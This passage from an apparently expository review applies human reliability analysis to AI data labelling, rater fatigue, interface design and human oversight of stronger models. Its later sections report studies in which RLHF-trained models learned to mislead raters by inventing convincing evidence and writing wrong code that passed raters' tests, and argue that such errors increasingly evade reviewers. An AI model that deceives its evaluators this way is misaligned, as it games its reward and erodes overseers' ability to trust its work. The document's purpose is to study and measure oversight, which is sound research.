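| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In Kern and colleagues' experiment, raters flagged the fewest tweets when both questions were on one screen, the layout that needs the fewest clicks. Some raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or a separate question may prompt people to flag tweets that don't deserve it. Kern and colleagues had no independent standard for hate speech, so they couldn't say which layout was most accurate.

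The layout also affected models trained on the labels. The model trained on one-screen labels was worst at predicting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. That model was at a disadvantage, though, because four-fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts.

Models had more trouble predicting offensive-language labels when raters made them in the second batch. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a reason, but hate speech labels didn't become harder to predict when they came second, as they should have if fatigue were the cause. Whatever the cause, anyone who switches layouts midway through a labelling programme could mistake the effect for a change in the content.

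### Ratings, choices and ties

Raters can score each answer separately instead of choosing between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same 500 pairs of answers. The two formats gave different results for 58% of pairs, including pairs where the answers had equal scores but a rater then preferred one. The inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. Raters also disagreed with each other within one format. When they chose directly, a rater's choice matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called it a tie.

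Some of the differences between scores and direct choices had a pattern. In the examples that Bansal and colleagues examined, raters gave higher scores to answers with more information but preferred the more accurate answer when they compared two directly. The format could also change which model appeared better. When people chose between answers, a system trained on choices beat the base model by 11.2 percentage points and one trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the system trained on choices won by 4 points and the one trained on scores by 5.

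Choosing between items seems to work better than scoring them when the goal is to rank them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 for choices and 0.70 for scores, where 1 means identical rankings. Choices also matched broad quality levels from an expert discussion in 92% of test cases, compared with 86% for scores. This second measure is closer to a test of accuracy than agreement is, although the standard was still expert taste. The experts made about 12 times as many choices as scores, but choices still did better when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers.

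A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good. Raters in *PARIKSHA* picked a winner in 53% of the pairs in which both answers contained made-up information. These labels weren't necessarily wrong, since one answer may have been less bad than the other, but a reward model trained on them would learn only which answer to score higher. Zhao and colleagues anchored the rankings to a fixed scale using scores on which the experts agreed. A labelling programme could similarly ask raters whether each answer is acceptable.

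Raters also need a way to rate two answers as equal, and how often they use it seems to depend on the instructions. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters could choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary, and the first four raters listed did so in 5 of 480 judgements. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people could freely mark answers as equally good and did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. The tasks differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

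In the second study, 41 of the 57 choices (72%) matched an AI judge's ranking. If the raters had been forced to choose on the other 39 pairs and had guessed, the match rate would have fallen to about 63%. But forced choices between similar answers aren't always guesses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. A tie option therefore removes some errors but also loses some real but slight preferences. It also leaves less training data if developers discard ties, as Bansal and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues kept them by using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that includes ties.

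### Question wording, training and beliefs about the agent

Instructions and training can change preferences even when raters see identical options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A rater could reasonably judge a route by the points it earned or by how good its decisions were. These criteria can lead to different choices because a vehicle that stops for a coin may end up further from the destination.

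Showing raters one of these measures made their choices follow it more closely, even though nobody told them to use it (about 40 people per group). Training people to apply a measure also worked (ten people per group). Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards points earned, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how closely choices followed decision quality. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the second question may have had an effect too small to detect.

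Training people to use one intended measure, counting points, made their choices more predictable, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed worse. Training had no detectable effect on choices when people learned to calculate decision quality in one game and then rated a different one. These people also reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to count points, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue.

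Raters' beliefs about an AI agent can matter too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

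People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A random person from the first group would be more cautious than a random person from the second about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and only 46 people per group after attention checks removed 113 of the 259 participants. The result is good evidence that beliefs can change preferences, but not of how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

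Whether the videos reduced errors depends on what the car can do. A fast route close to a cliff is better for a car that can follow it exactly, but bad for one that sometimes swerves. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that agents generally performed best when the labels assumed roughly the right level of skill. They recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them recent examples of its behaviour between batches of labels. An unrepresentative video would make the labels worse, and raters would share the same errors because they would all see it.

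Asking raters to reflect can also shift their labels, even without new information about the item. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), raters who first completed a step meant to draw on their lived experience rated harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for the others. Their labels also varied more. The study had no standard of correctness, so these raters could have been better at recognizing harm or had a lower threshold for reporting it.

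### Comparison with HRA's interface and procedure factors

Most of these changes would fall under ergonomics, procedures or training in SPAR-H, but its levels are too broad to help an analyst choose between designs. An analyst can rate a screen as good, poor or misleading without saying whether to split the answers into claims or remove the highlighting. IDHEAS-ECA is more specific and has a weight for important items that do not stand out, which is the problem DxHF is meant to fix. But pre-filled labels and question wording probably have much of their effect on decision-making, for which IDHEAS-ECA has no interface weight.

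| Change | Effect on errors | Closest SPAR-H factor |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting answers into claims | Reduced them, judged by existing labels | Ergonomics and interface |
| Requiring a corrected figure | Mostly moved them: fewer false rejections, more missed errors | Procedures |
| Pre-highlighting AI labels | Moved labels towards the AI's; accuracy unknown | Ergonomics and interface |
| Randomising answer order | Keeps position errors from favouring one model | None |
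| Separating questions | Moved labels towards more flags; accuracy unknown | Ergonomics and interface |
| Choices instead of scores | Probably reduced errors in ranking | None |
| Offering a tie | Probably removes some guesses, with fewer usable labels | Procedures |
| Changing beliefs about the agent | Moved preferences; helps only if the beliefs are accurate | Experience and training |

SPAR-H's multipliers also look too large for an ordinary redesign. Its smallest interface effect, the one for a good interface, halves the HEP, whereas DxHF reduced the odds of disagreeing with the existing label by about a fifth. This comparison doesn't test SPAR-H directly, because the ordinary screen was already usable and the existing labels contain errors, but an ordinary redesign would probably cut errors by less than half.

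To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as DxHF's, a programme would need about 1,600 labels on each screen, and more if each rater supplied many of them. It should also count missed errors and false alarms separately, because a change like the correction requirement can alter the mix of errors while hardly affecting overall accuracy.

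## Records from working annotation programmes

Most experiments on raters last less than an hour. Companies that label data have records of weeks or months of work, sometimes with an expert's verdict on each label. These records can show whether errors are more common under the conditions listed in HRA, but they are weaker evidence that the conditions cause the errors, because nobody assigned raters, items or working hours at random.

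### Predicting errors in Apple's search ratings

Apple pays people to rate search results for music, video and mobile apps. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation*, which three Apple employees first released in 2023, uses 42,611 of these ratings by 751 raters across 23 national storefronts. For each rating, the rater saw one search query and one result, and chose one of five categories from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". For the query "Master of Puppets", for example, the Metallica song would be perfect and a Taylor Swift song unacceptable.

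Experts who had helped develop the guidelines audited all of these ratings and found that about 10% broke the guidelines. An expert audit is a better standard than a majority vote, but if the experts saw the original rating before deciding whether to overturn it, they may have let some errors stand.

The researchers trained a model to predict which ratings were errors, using 50 pieces of information about the item, the rater's record, the session and what the rater did on the task. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct rating. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

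On ratings held back from training, the AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for both apps and video. One model trained on all three kinds of search did about as well as the separate models. But a model trained only on video scored 0.56 on apps, so a programme that adds a new kind of task probably needs audited examples of it. The researchers held back individual ratings at random, rather than all the ratings from some raters, so the model would probably do worse on people it had no record of.

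### How much time in the session added

The researchers used SHAP values to measure how far each piece of information moves the model's prediction on average. Adding these values up for the combined model gives the approximate shares below.

| Kind of information | Number of pieces | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Past error rates, experience, recent workload and entry-test results | 34 | 60% |
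| The item, type of search and storefront | 11 | 23% |
| The rating given, time taken and length of any comment | 3 | 14% |
| Position in the session and time since it began | 2 | 3% |

The session's share ranged from about 2% in the app model to 8% in the video model. The rater's error rate over the previous 28 days changed the combined model's predictions about three times as much as the two session measures together.

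Fatigue may matter more than this comparison suggests, because the model uses 34 measures of the rater's history, many of them nearly the same, and only two of the session. On average, a session measure changes the prediction about three-quarters as much as a history measure. The history measures also capture routine fatigue. A rater who always works after a full day at another job will make more errors every week, and the model will attribute them to that rater's history.

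The published values don't show whether the risk rose or fell as a session went on. The researchers also didn't retrain the model without the session measures, which would have shown how much those measures add to the AUC.

Experience and item difficulty are also performance-shaping factors, and the measures closest to them carried much more weight than session time. Time since joining, for instance, had about twice the combined weight of the two session measures. That could be because raters improve with practice or because the worse ones leave. The data didn't include time limits, interface quality or guideline clarity, so the study can't test those factors.

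### Auditing the riskiest labels first

Even a moderately good prediction helps a programme decide which labels an expert should check. If Apple's experts had checked the music ratings in order of predicted risk, they would have found 80% of the errors in about 3,000 checks, compared with about 5,000 if they had checked at random. In the first 100 checks, they would have been more than four times as likely to find an error as with random checking. The researchers calculated these savings from past audits, not a live trial.

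The test set had 6,151 music ratings, which at a 10% error rate would include about 615 errors. If 3,000 checks found 80% of them, about 16% of the checked ratings were wrong, and about 4% of the unchecked ratings would be. A programme could accept that if all errors did about the same harm, but a model trained mostly on ordinary errors might score a rare and dangerous one as low-risk.

A manager who took 16% as the programme's overall error rate would overestimate it by more than half. The researchers warn against this mistake. They also warn that experts may become too ready to overturn labels if they know the most suspicious ones come first. Showing experts the selected labels in random order avoids the second problem. A programme can avoid the first by also auditing a small random sample and estimating the overall error rate from that sample alone.

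Most of the information the model uses is available before anyone rates the item, so a programme could also use its predictions to decide who rates which item. The researchers say pilot studies of this were encouraging but give no results.

### A million answers from a professional platform

A later, larger dataset has a weaker standard of correctness but a better measure of time at work. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.04 million answers that 94 raters gave over six days. The raters saw objects cropped from street scenes and answered questions such as whether the object was a human being, taking 0.9 seconds on average. About 4.2% of answers counted against the rater, either because they differed from the majority or because they were "can't solve".

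Their model of the probability *p* of such an answer is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u_{\text{image}} + v_{\text{rater}} + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \text{controls}$$

Here *t* is the number of hours the rater has worked without a gap of more than ten minutes. The controls are question type and day. In the full model, the odds of disagreeing with the majority fall by nearly 40% over the first hour and a half. They return to their starting level after a little over three hours and are nearly twice that level by four hours.

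The rise after three hours, which looks like fatigue, is probably based on little data, because half of the work sessions lasted 41 minutes or less. The formula also forces the curve to be symmetrical, so a steep early improvement produces a steep rise later. The early improvement could come from practice, or from raters quitting when they were having a bad day.

Time at work added little to the predictions, raising the AUC by 0.009 over a model with only the controls. Adding the rater's identity to that model raised the AUC by a further 0.072, while adding the image instead raised it by 0.138. These comparisons favour the rater and the image somewhat, because the researchers measured the AUC on the same answers they used to fit the models. But the fitted effects are also large. The odds of disagreement were about 3.3 times as high for a rater one standard deviation worse than average as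 for an average rater, and about 3.5 times as high for an image one standard deviation harder than average as for an average image.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 176,000 answers from 18 other raters. Disagreement again seemed to increase with long stretches of work, but the pattern disappeared once the model accounted for who the raters were, most likely because the raters who worked longest also disagreed most. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues list fatigue among the main drivers of disagreement, but their figures provide much stronger support for differences among images and among raters.

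They used the predictions to cancel repeat answers before collecting them. In a simulation on past data, this removed 35% of the repeat answers and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. That saves money, but the cancelled answers are those most likely to disagree with the majority, and on misleading items the dissenters are right. The rule protects items on which more than a fifth of the early answers disagree, but not items that mislead nearly everyone.

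The cuts also affected raters unevenly. At the 35% level, nine of 87 raters lost more than half of their work, while 19 lost none. If raters were paid by the item, some of them would lose much of their income because a model predicted that they would disagree.

### Accuracy over longer periods

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from an older study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which examined about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers described parts of pictures, wrote questions and answers about pictures, or checked other people's answers. The most active 1% of those describing pictures each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

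| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

These averages cover only people who completed at least 100 tasks, so they leave out anyone who tired of the work and stopped sooner. The researchers also measured time as a share of each person's whole period on the task. That period could span many days, so the averages might not show a rater getting worse each evening and recovering overnight.

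Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers in which they varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted. Workers didn't adjust their accuracy to match, and those below a high threshold tended to leave. This suggests that people's accuracy is fairly stable, and it shows that a programme's average can improve without anyone getting better. Workers' accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4%, so a programme can estimate a rater's accuracy early on.

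Some raters can get worse even when the average does not. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine raters in a picture-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the attention checks. However, chance would produce some falls of this size. If 1,000 raters each labelled 200 pictures with a steady accuracy of 90%, about seven would appear to decline that much.

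Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning, so the odds of a false alarm nearly doubled. Reading mammograms takes much more judgement than recognising a frog in a small picture, and in that respect it is closer to comparing two technical answers.

The paper's system uses an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether the expert or a model should handle the next case. It outperformed systems that ignored changes over time, but the experts in these tests were simulated. To copy it, a labelling programme would need to check raters' answers often enough to notice a decline, perhaps by mixing in test items with known answers.

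### Longer runs of the same label

Runs of identical labels are a possible warning sign that can be measured without an answer key. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a short training round and seven main batches. Agreement between pairs of raters, calculated from the published kappa scores, fell from about 94% in the first batch to 68% in the last. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two raters and weaker for the third.

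The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labelling, but the runs aren't long. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run length is:

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of items with label *k*. In the final dataset, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so even careful raters would produce runs averaging about 1.6 items. If one batch were 7% positive, 38% negative and 55% neutral, the average would be 1.8. A batch with fewer positive tweets could therefore explain much of the increase without any loss of attention. A programme that uses run length as an alarm should compare it with the length expected from the label mix, or reshuffle the items and see whether the runs persist.

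The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last rater's labels. Raters agreed almost perfectly on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, but only about 72% of the time when more than a day separated the first and last labels. Agreement didn't depend much on tweet length, and raters were no faster on tweets they disagreed about.

The researchers recommend having everyone label a batch within a short window. This might make the labels more alike without making them more accurate, and the study couldn't check accuracy because it had no independent standard of correctness. The gaps were also longest in the late batches, so any apparent effect of a gap could be due to something else that changed over the project.

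Agreement fell most sharply in a batch that coincided with university tests and assignment deadlines, and the last batch ran towards the end of the semester. If the student annotators were tired, their coursework may have been the cause, which no labelling log would record.

### Guidelines, feedback and review

Records from one programme can't show the effect of anything that is the same for everyone in it. If all the raters use the same confusing guidelines, the confusion won't help a model like Apple's separate good labels from bad ones. Interviews are a better way to find causes of this kind.

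*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 interviews with 20 experts who work on automated driving. They came from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker and several of its suppliers. The researchers sorted the problems the experts described into 18 types, grouped under completeness, accuracy and consistency. Some types, such as a wrong class label, are errors in the usual sense, while others, such as the lack of a feedback loop, are better described as causes of errors.

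Poor instructions came up most often under both accuracy and consistency. One expert objected to 140-page guidelines. Another described teams arguing over which pedestrians were "relevant" because the guidelines didn't define the word. A rater with a few seconds per object has at least as much reason to ignore 140 pages of guidelines as Swain and Guttmann's maintenance crew, which ignored a procedure because it was inconvenient.

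Carmakers' requirements passed through several companies before reaching the raters and could arrive incomplete or altered. Raters often didn't know what the data was for, and one expert thought they could do better work if they knew. When a requirement changes on the way, every rater gets the same wrong version, so they make the same errors and a majority vote won't remove them.

The lack of a feedback loop was one of the completeness problems the experts mentioned most often. Raters who never learn about their mistakes repeat them, and the experts said reviewing enough of the work by hand was too expensive. Automated labels made this worse, because some raters trusted the tool and approved whatever it suggested.

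Experts also blamed fatigue for wrong labels, badly drawn boxes and missing details, but they mentioned it less often than instructions or feedback. That ranking needs some caution because most of the interviewees were engineers, quality specialists and researchers, and people who draw boxes all day might put fatigue higher. How often experts mentioned a problem also does not measure how many errors it causes, and the researchers excluded problems mentioned three times or fewer from the 18 types.

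### Working conditions in AI rating

The time limits that the press reported for Google's raters, such as 15 minutes or three, are far tighter than those in Hata and colleagues' data. Workers there had two and a half hours for picture tasks that took about four minutes, and they could leave whenever they liked. Their steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that raters who have short timers and need to keep their contracts would also stay accurate.

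The workers earned a fixed amount per task, set so that they could make about $6 an hour. They became faster with experience and stayed about as accurate. Paying per task doesn't seem to ruin quality when the task is simple, the time limit is generous and other people check the work. It could still do so on long technical comparisons, where skipping a fact check saves several minutes and nobody is likely to notice.

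A change in guidelines can also raise the error rate suddenly. For example, a change like the one that stopped Gemini's raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise means that raters start to label harder items. If the logs don't record which version of the guidelines applied, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the raters had become worse at the task.

There is less evidence on how distressing material affects accuracy than on any other condition. Neither Apple's search ratings nor the street scenes involved much of it, so they can't be used to test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that strain makes raters favour validating replies. Labelling companies could test it by comparing each rater's choices on a fixed set of ordinary prompts before and after a period of safety work.

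### Separating raters, items and conditions

Recruitment can also produce trends in quality over time. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, recruited online raters in several rounds. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. On a graph of quality by date, the decline would have looked like fatigue, although these raters had only just started. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and in later studies they recruited everyone at once.

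A programme can separate the effects of the rater, the item and the occasion only if several people label the same items and some of them label those items more than once. Chew and colleagues warn that the three effects are easily confused when there are few raters or repeats. If each item gets one label and the hard items arrive late in the day, no statistical model can separate the effect of difficulty from that of fatigue. The researchers recommend recording time on task and the context of each session, and they describe the extra cost as modest.

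Hidden repeats can measure a rater's consistency with little extra work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. The passages came in random order, and each rater unknowingly saw 80 of them twice. One rater gave the same label both times to 61 of the repeated passages, and the other to 67. The second rater found 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. This suggests a shift in the rater's standards between days more than tiredness during a session.

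Random order also protects comparisons between groups of items, since any drift in the rater affects all the groups about equally. Drift can still distort the overall rate, which nearly doubled in this case.

Companies already change conditions for business reasons, and they could learn from those changes. Suppose a company halves the time limit on one project and keeps it on a similar one. Audited errors rise from 10% to 16% on the first project and from 10% to 12% on the second. The estimated effect of the shorter limit is:

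$$(16\% - 10\%) - (12\% - 10\%) = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

This assumes that the two projects would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate would be too low if the company cut the limit because the items had become easier. If the best raters quit because of the new limit, the estimate would be too high as a measure of the effect of haste alone. Introducing the limit for a randomly chosen half of the raters before the rest would remove the first problem and show how many raters the limit drives away.

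## Experiments with people judging stronger AI systems

The experts who audited Apple's search ratings could usually tell when a rater was wrong. When people judge an AI system on a subject where it outperforms them, there may be no such expert to check their judgments. Researchers simulate this situation with questions that have known answers but are too hard for the participants to answer reliably on their own.

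### People who have seen the AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can improve on an AI that they know is right most of the time. In one study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had already run the questions through the model and arranged them so that its answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

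Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 56% to 71%, but accepting its original answer every time would have given 75%. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. They scored 73% and the rest 69%, a difference that could be due to chance, although an exploratory analysis found that they did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong. Telling people about a possible bonus had no detectable effect. The bonus depended on how well GPT-3.5 did when it imitated their questioning, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of paying people for correct answers.

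Participants were right about 82% of the time when the model's original answer was right, and 38% of the time (72 of 192 conversations) when it was wrong. The 38% slightly overstates how well people judged wrong answers, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model had switched to the correct answer. In another 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

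The other study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. People with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for people without it.

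Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists were likely to help a non-expert, so following them may have wasted time. Among the first participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% and 74%, p = 0.027). This difference disappeared in a later group, after the researchers had changed the instructions and added $15 for each correct answer.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and the $15 didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that three statements in an explanation are true may trust its conclusion, even though a fourth is wrong. This is plausible, but the questions could also be ones where even unbiased research leads to wrong answers. Ten people who did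 the research without seeing any AI answer still got 27% wrong. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, so skill at research may matter more than the kind of help.

Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022, when people working with a model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants gave their own answers when they knew them and accepted the model's answers otherwise. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require skill at judging the model's reasoning.

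### Human judges of debates

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that people judge more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer. Their consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. This made it easy to compare how judges handled right and wrong advice, but a real assistant is usually right much more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a modern model that argued for the answer it chose.

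Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed with a stronger consultant more often and became less accurate as a result. A debate should counter this, since the judge hears an objection to every persuasive argument. In Whaley and Kelly's terms, the objection is new information that could break the dependence between the AI's error and the judge's error. But a judge who doesn't know the subject may not recognise a good objection.

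In early experiments at OpenAI with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose flaw was hard to find, according to AISI's agenda. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but Michael and colleagues didn't use it. Cross-examination is hard to test with human debaters because it requires questioning a debater exactly as they were at an earlier point, which is possible with a saved copy of a model but not with a person.

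### Help with checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways of helping raters check facts, extending work that Bridgers and colleagues described in 2024. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses was accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among raters.

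The AI was less accurate than the raters' majority vote on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident (60.5% versus 71.3%). Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. The table shows individual accuracy for some of these kinds of help.

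| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-turn debate | No clear change | No clear change |

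Quoted evidence was the only help that made raters more accurate overall. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right but misled raters when they were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't fix this. Raters may have ignored the debate, which would explain why it neither helped nor harmed them.

In a larger trial where raters saw quoted evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because these votes were compared with unaided votes from an earlier round and many raters could have taken part in both. By a later round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. By then, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence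 made them less accurate.

The same tool helped beginners but had no effect on practised raters. HRA would normally use one multiplier for the tool and another for the rater's experience, but here the tool's multiplier would have to vary with experience.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the same group of raters approved wrong answers before and after a model's training. The study used two models, both small by 2024 standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

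| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.7 |
| Passages: general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.7 |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 2.2 |

Training the models made the raters approve more outputs but barely increased the number that were correct. For the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests even when it was wrong. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

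The time limits, interface, instructions and raters stayed the same, so an HRA based on working conditions would have predicted no change. An analyst who noticed the tangled code might have raised the complexity rating to moderate, and SPAR-H's multiplier of 2 would then have been close to the measured 2.2. But the analyst would have had to inspect the trained model's programs before making that estimate.

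These results have limitations. Readers had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words and were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training, so people with more time might be harder to mislead. The reward for programs also didn't come from human labels. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had written about two simple tests each. This was a reasonable imitation of the raters, but a strict test suite would have left fewer gaps to exploit. In a further experiment, models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the models to mislead people.

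### When the task adapts to the rater

HRA assumes that the task stays the same while the analyst studies the person. For example, a valve's label does not become more confusing even if operators misread it for years. But training a model on raters' approval changes the model, and can lead it to make more of the mistakes they overlook.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. In 80 of them the flaw is obvious and raters miss it 10% of the time, while in the other 20 it is subtle and they miss it 70% of the time. They approve 22 of the 100, so the HEP for spotting a wrong answer is 0.22. Here are two ways training could change this:

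| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Wrong answers approved | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Training removes most obvious flaws | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.40 |
| Training makes most obvious flaws subtle | 20 | 80 | 58 | 0.58 |

The raters are equally good at spotting each kind of flaw in all three rows, but the HEP measured before training is badly wrong afterwards. A higher HEP doesn't always mean that more wrong answers get through, and in the middle row fewer do than before training. Wen and colleagues' results look more like the last row, since the models hardly became more accurate.

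Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this reasoning to AI agents that carry out safety research. Much of that research has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. If developers train the agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to share their errors.

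In most fields, people eventually discover such mistakes when a later experiment fails or a product breaks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They accept that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch, but argue that training tends to make errors harder to find. They don't estimate how quickly this happens.

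The best reply is to measure the human error probability again after each round of training. The programme could plant errors in the work reviewers receive, without telling them where, and count how many they miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.22 to 0.40, it would need about 100 planted errors before training and 100 after. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team uses a model to hide errors in research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest using tasks that an expert can check but the reviewer can't, or completed research whose results are too recent for the model to know.

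Planted errors have to resemble the ones that training leaves behind. In the example, a team that planted only obvious flaws would measure an HEP of 0.10 every time and conclude that nothing had changed. It would be safer if experts with plenty of time also rechecked a random sample of the trained model's real outputs, including ones that raters approved. This check would still miss errors that the experts can't recognise.

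*Alignment is not solved*, an essay about automating alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic. It describes the shift to automated research as a series of small improvements, which would let people adjust their safeguards along the way, though it says that tasks requiring research taste could become a bottleneck. Small steps make repeated measurement easier, but they don't provide the known answers that such measurement requires.

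### Experts who compare research proposals

Even experts sometimes have no known correct answers to judge against. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each set of proposals, the experimenters checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

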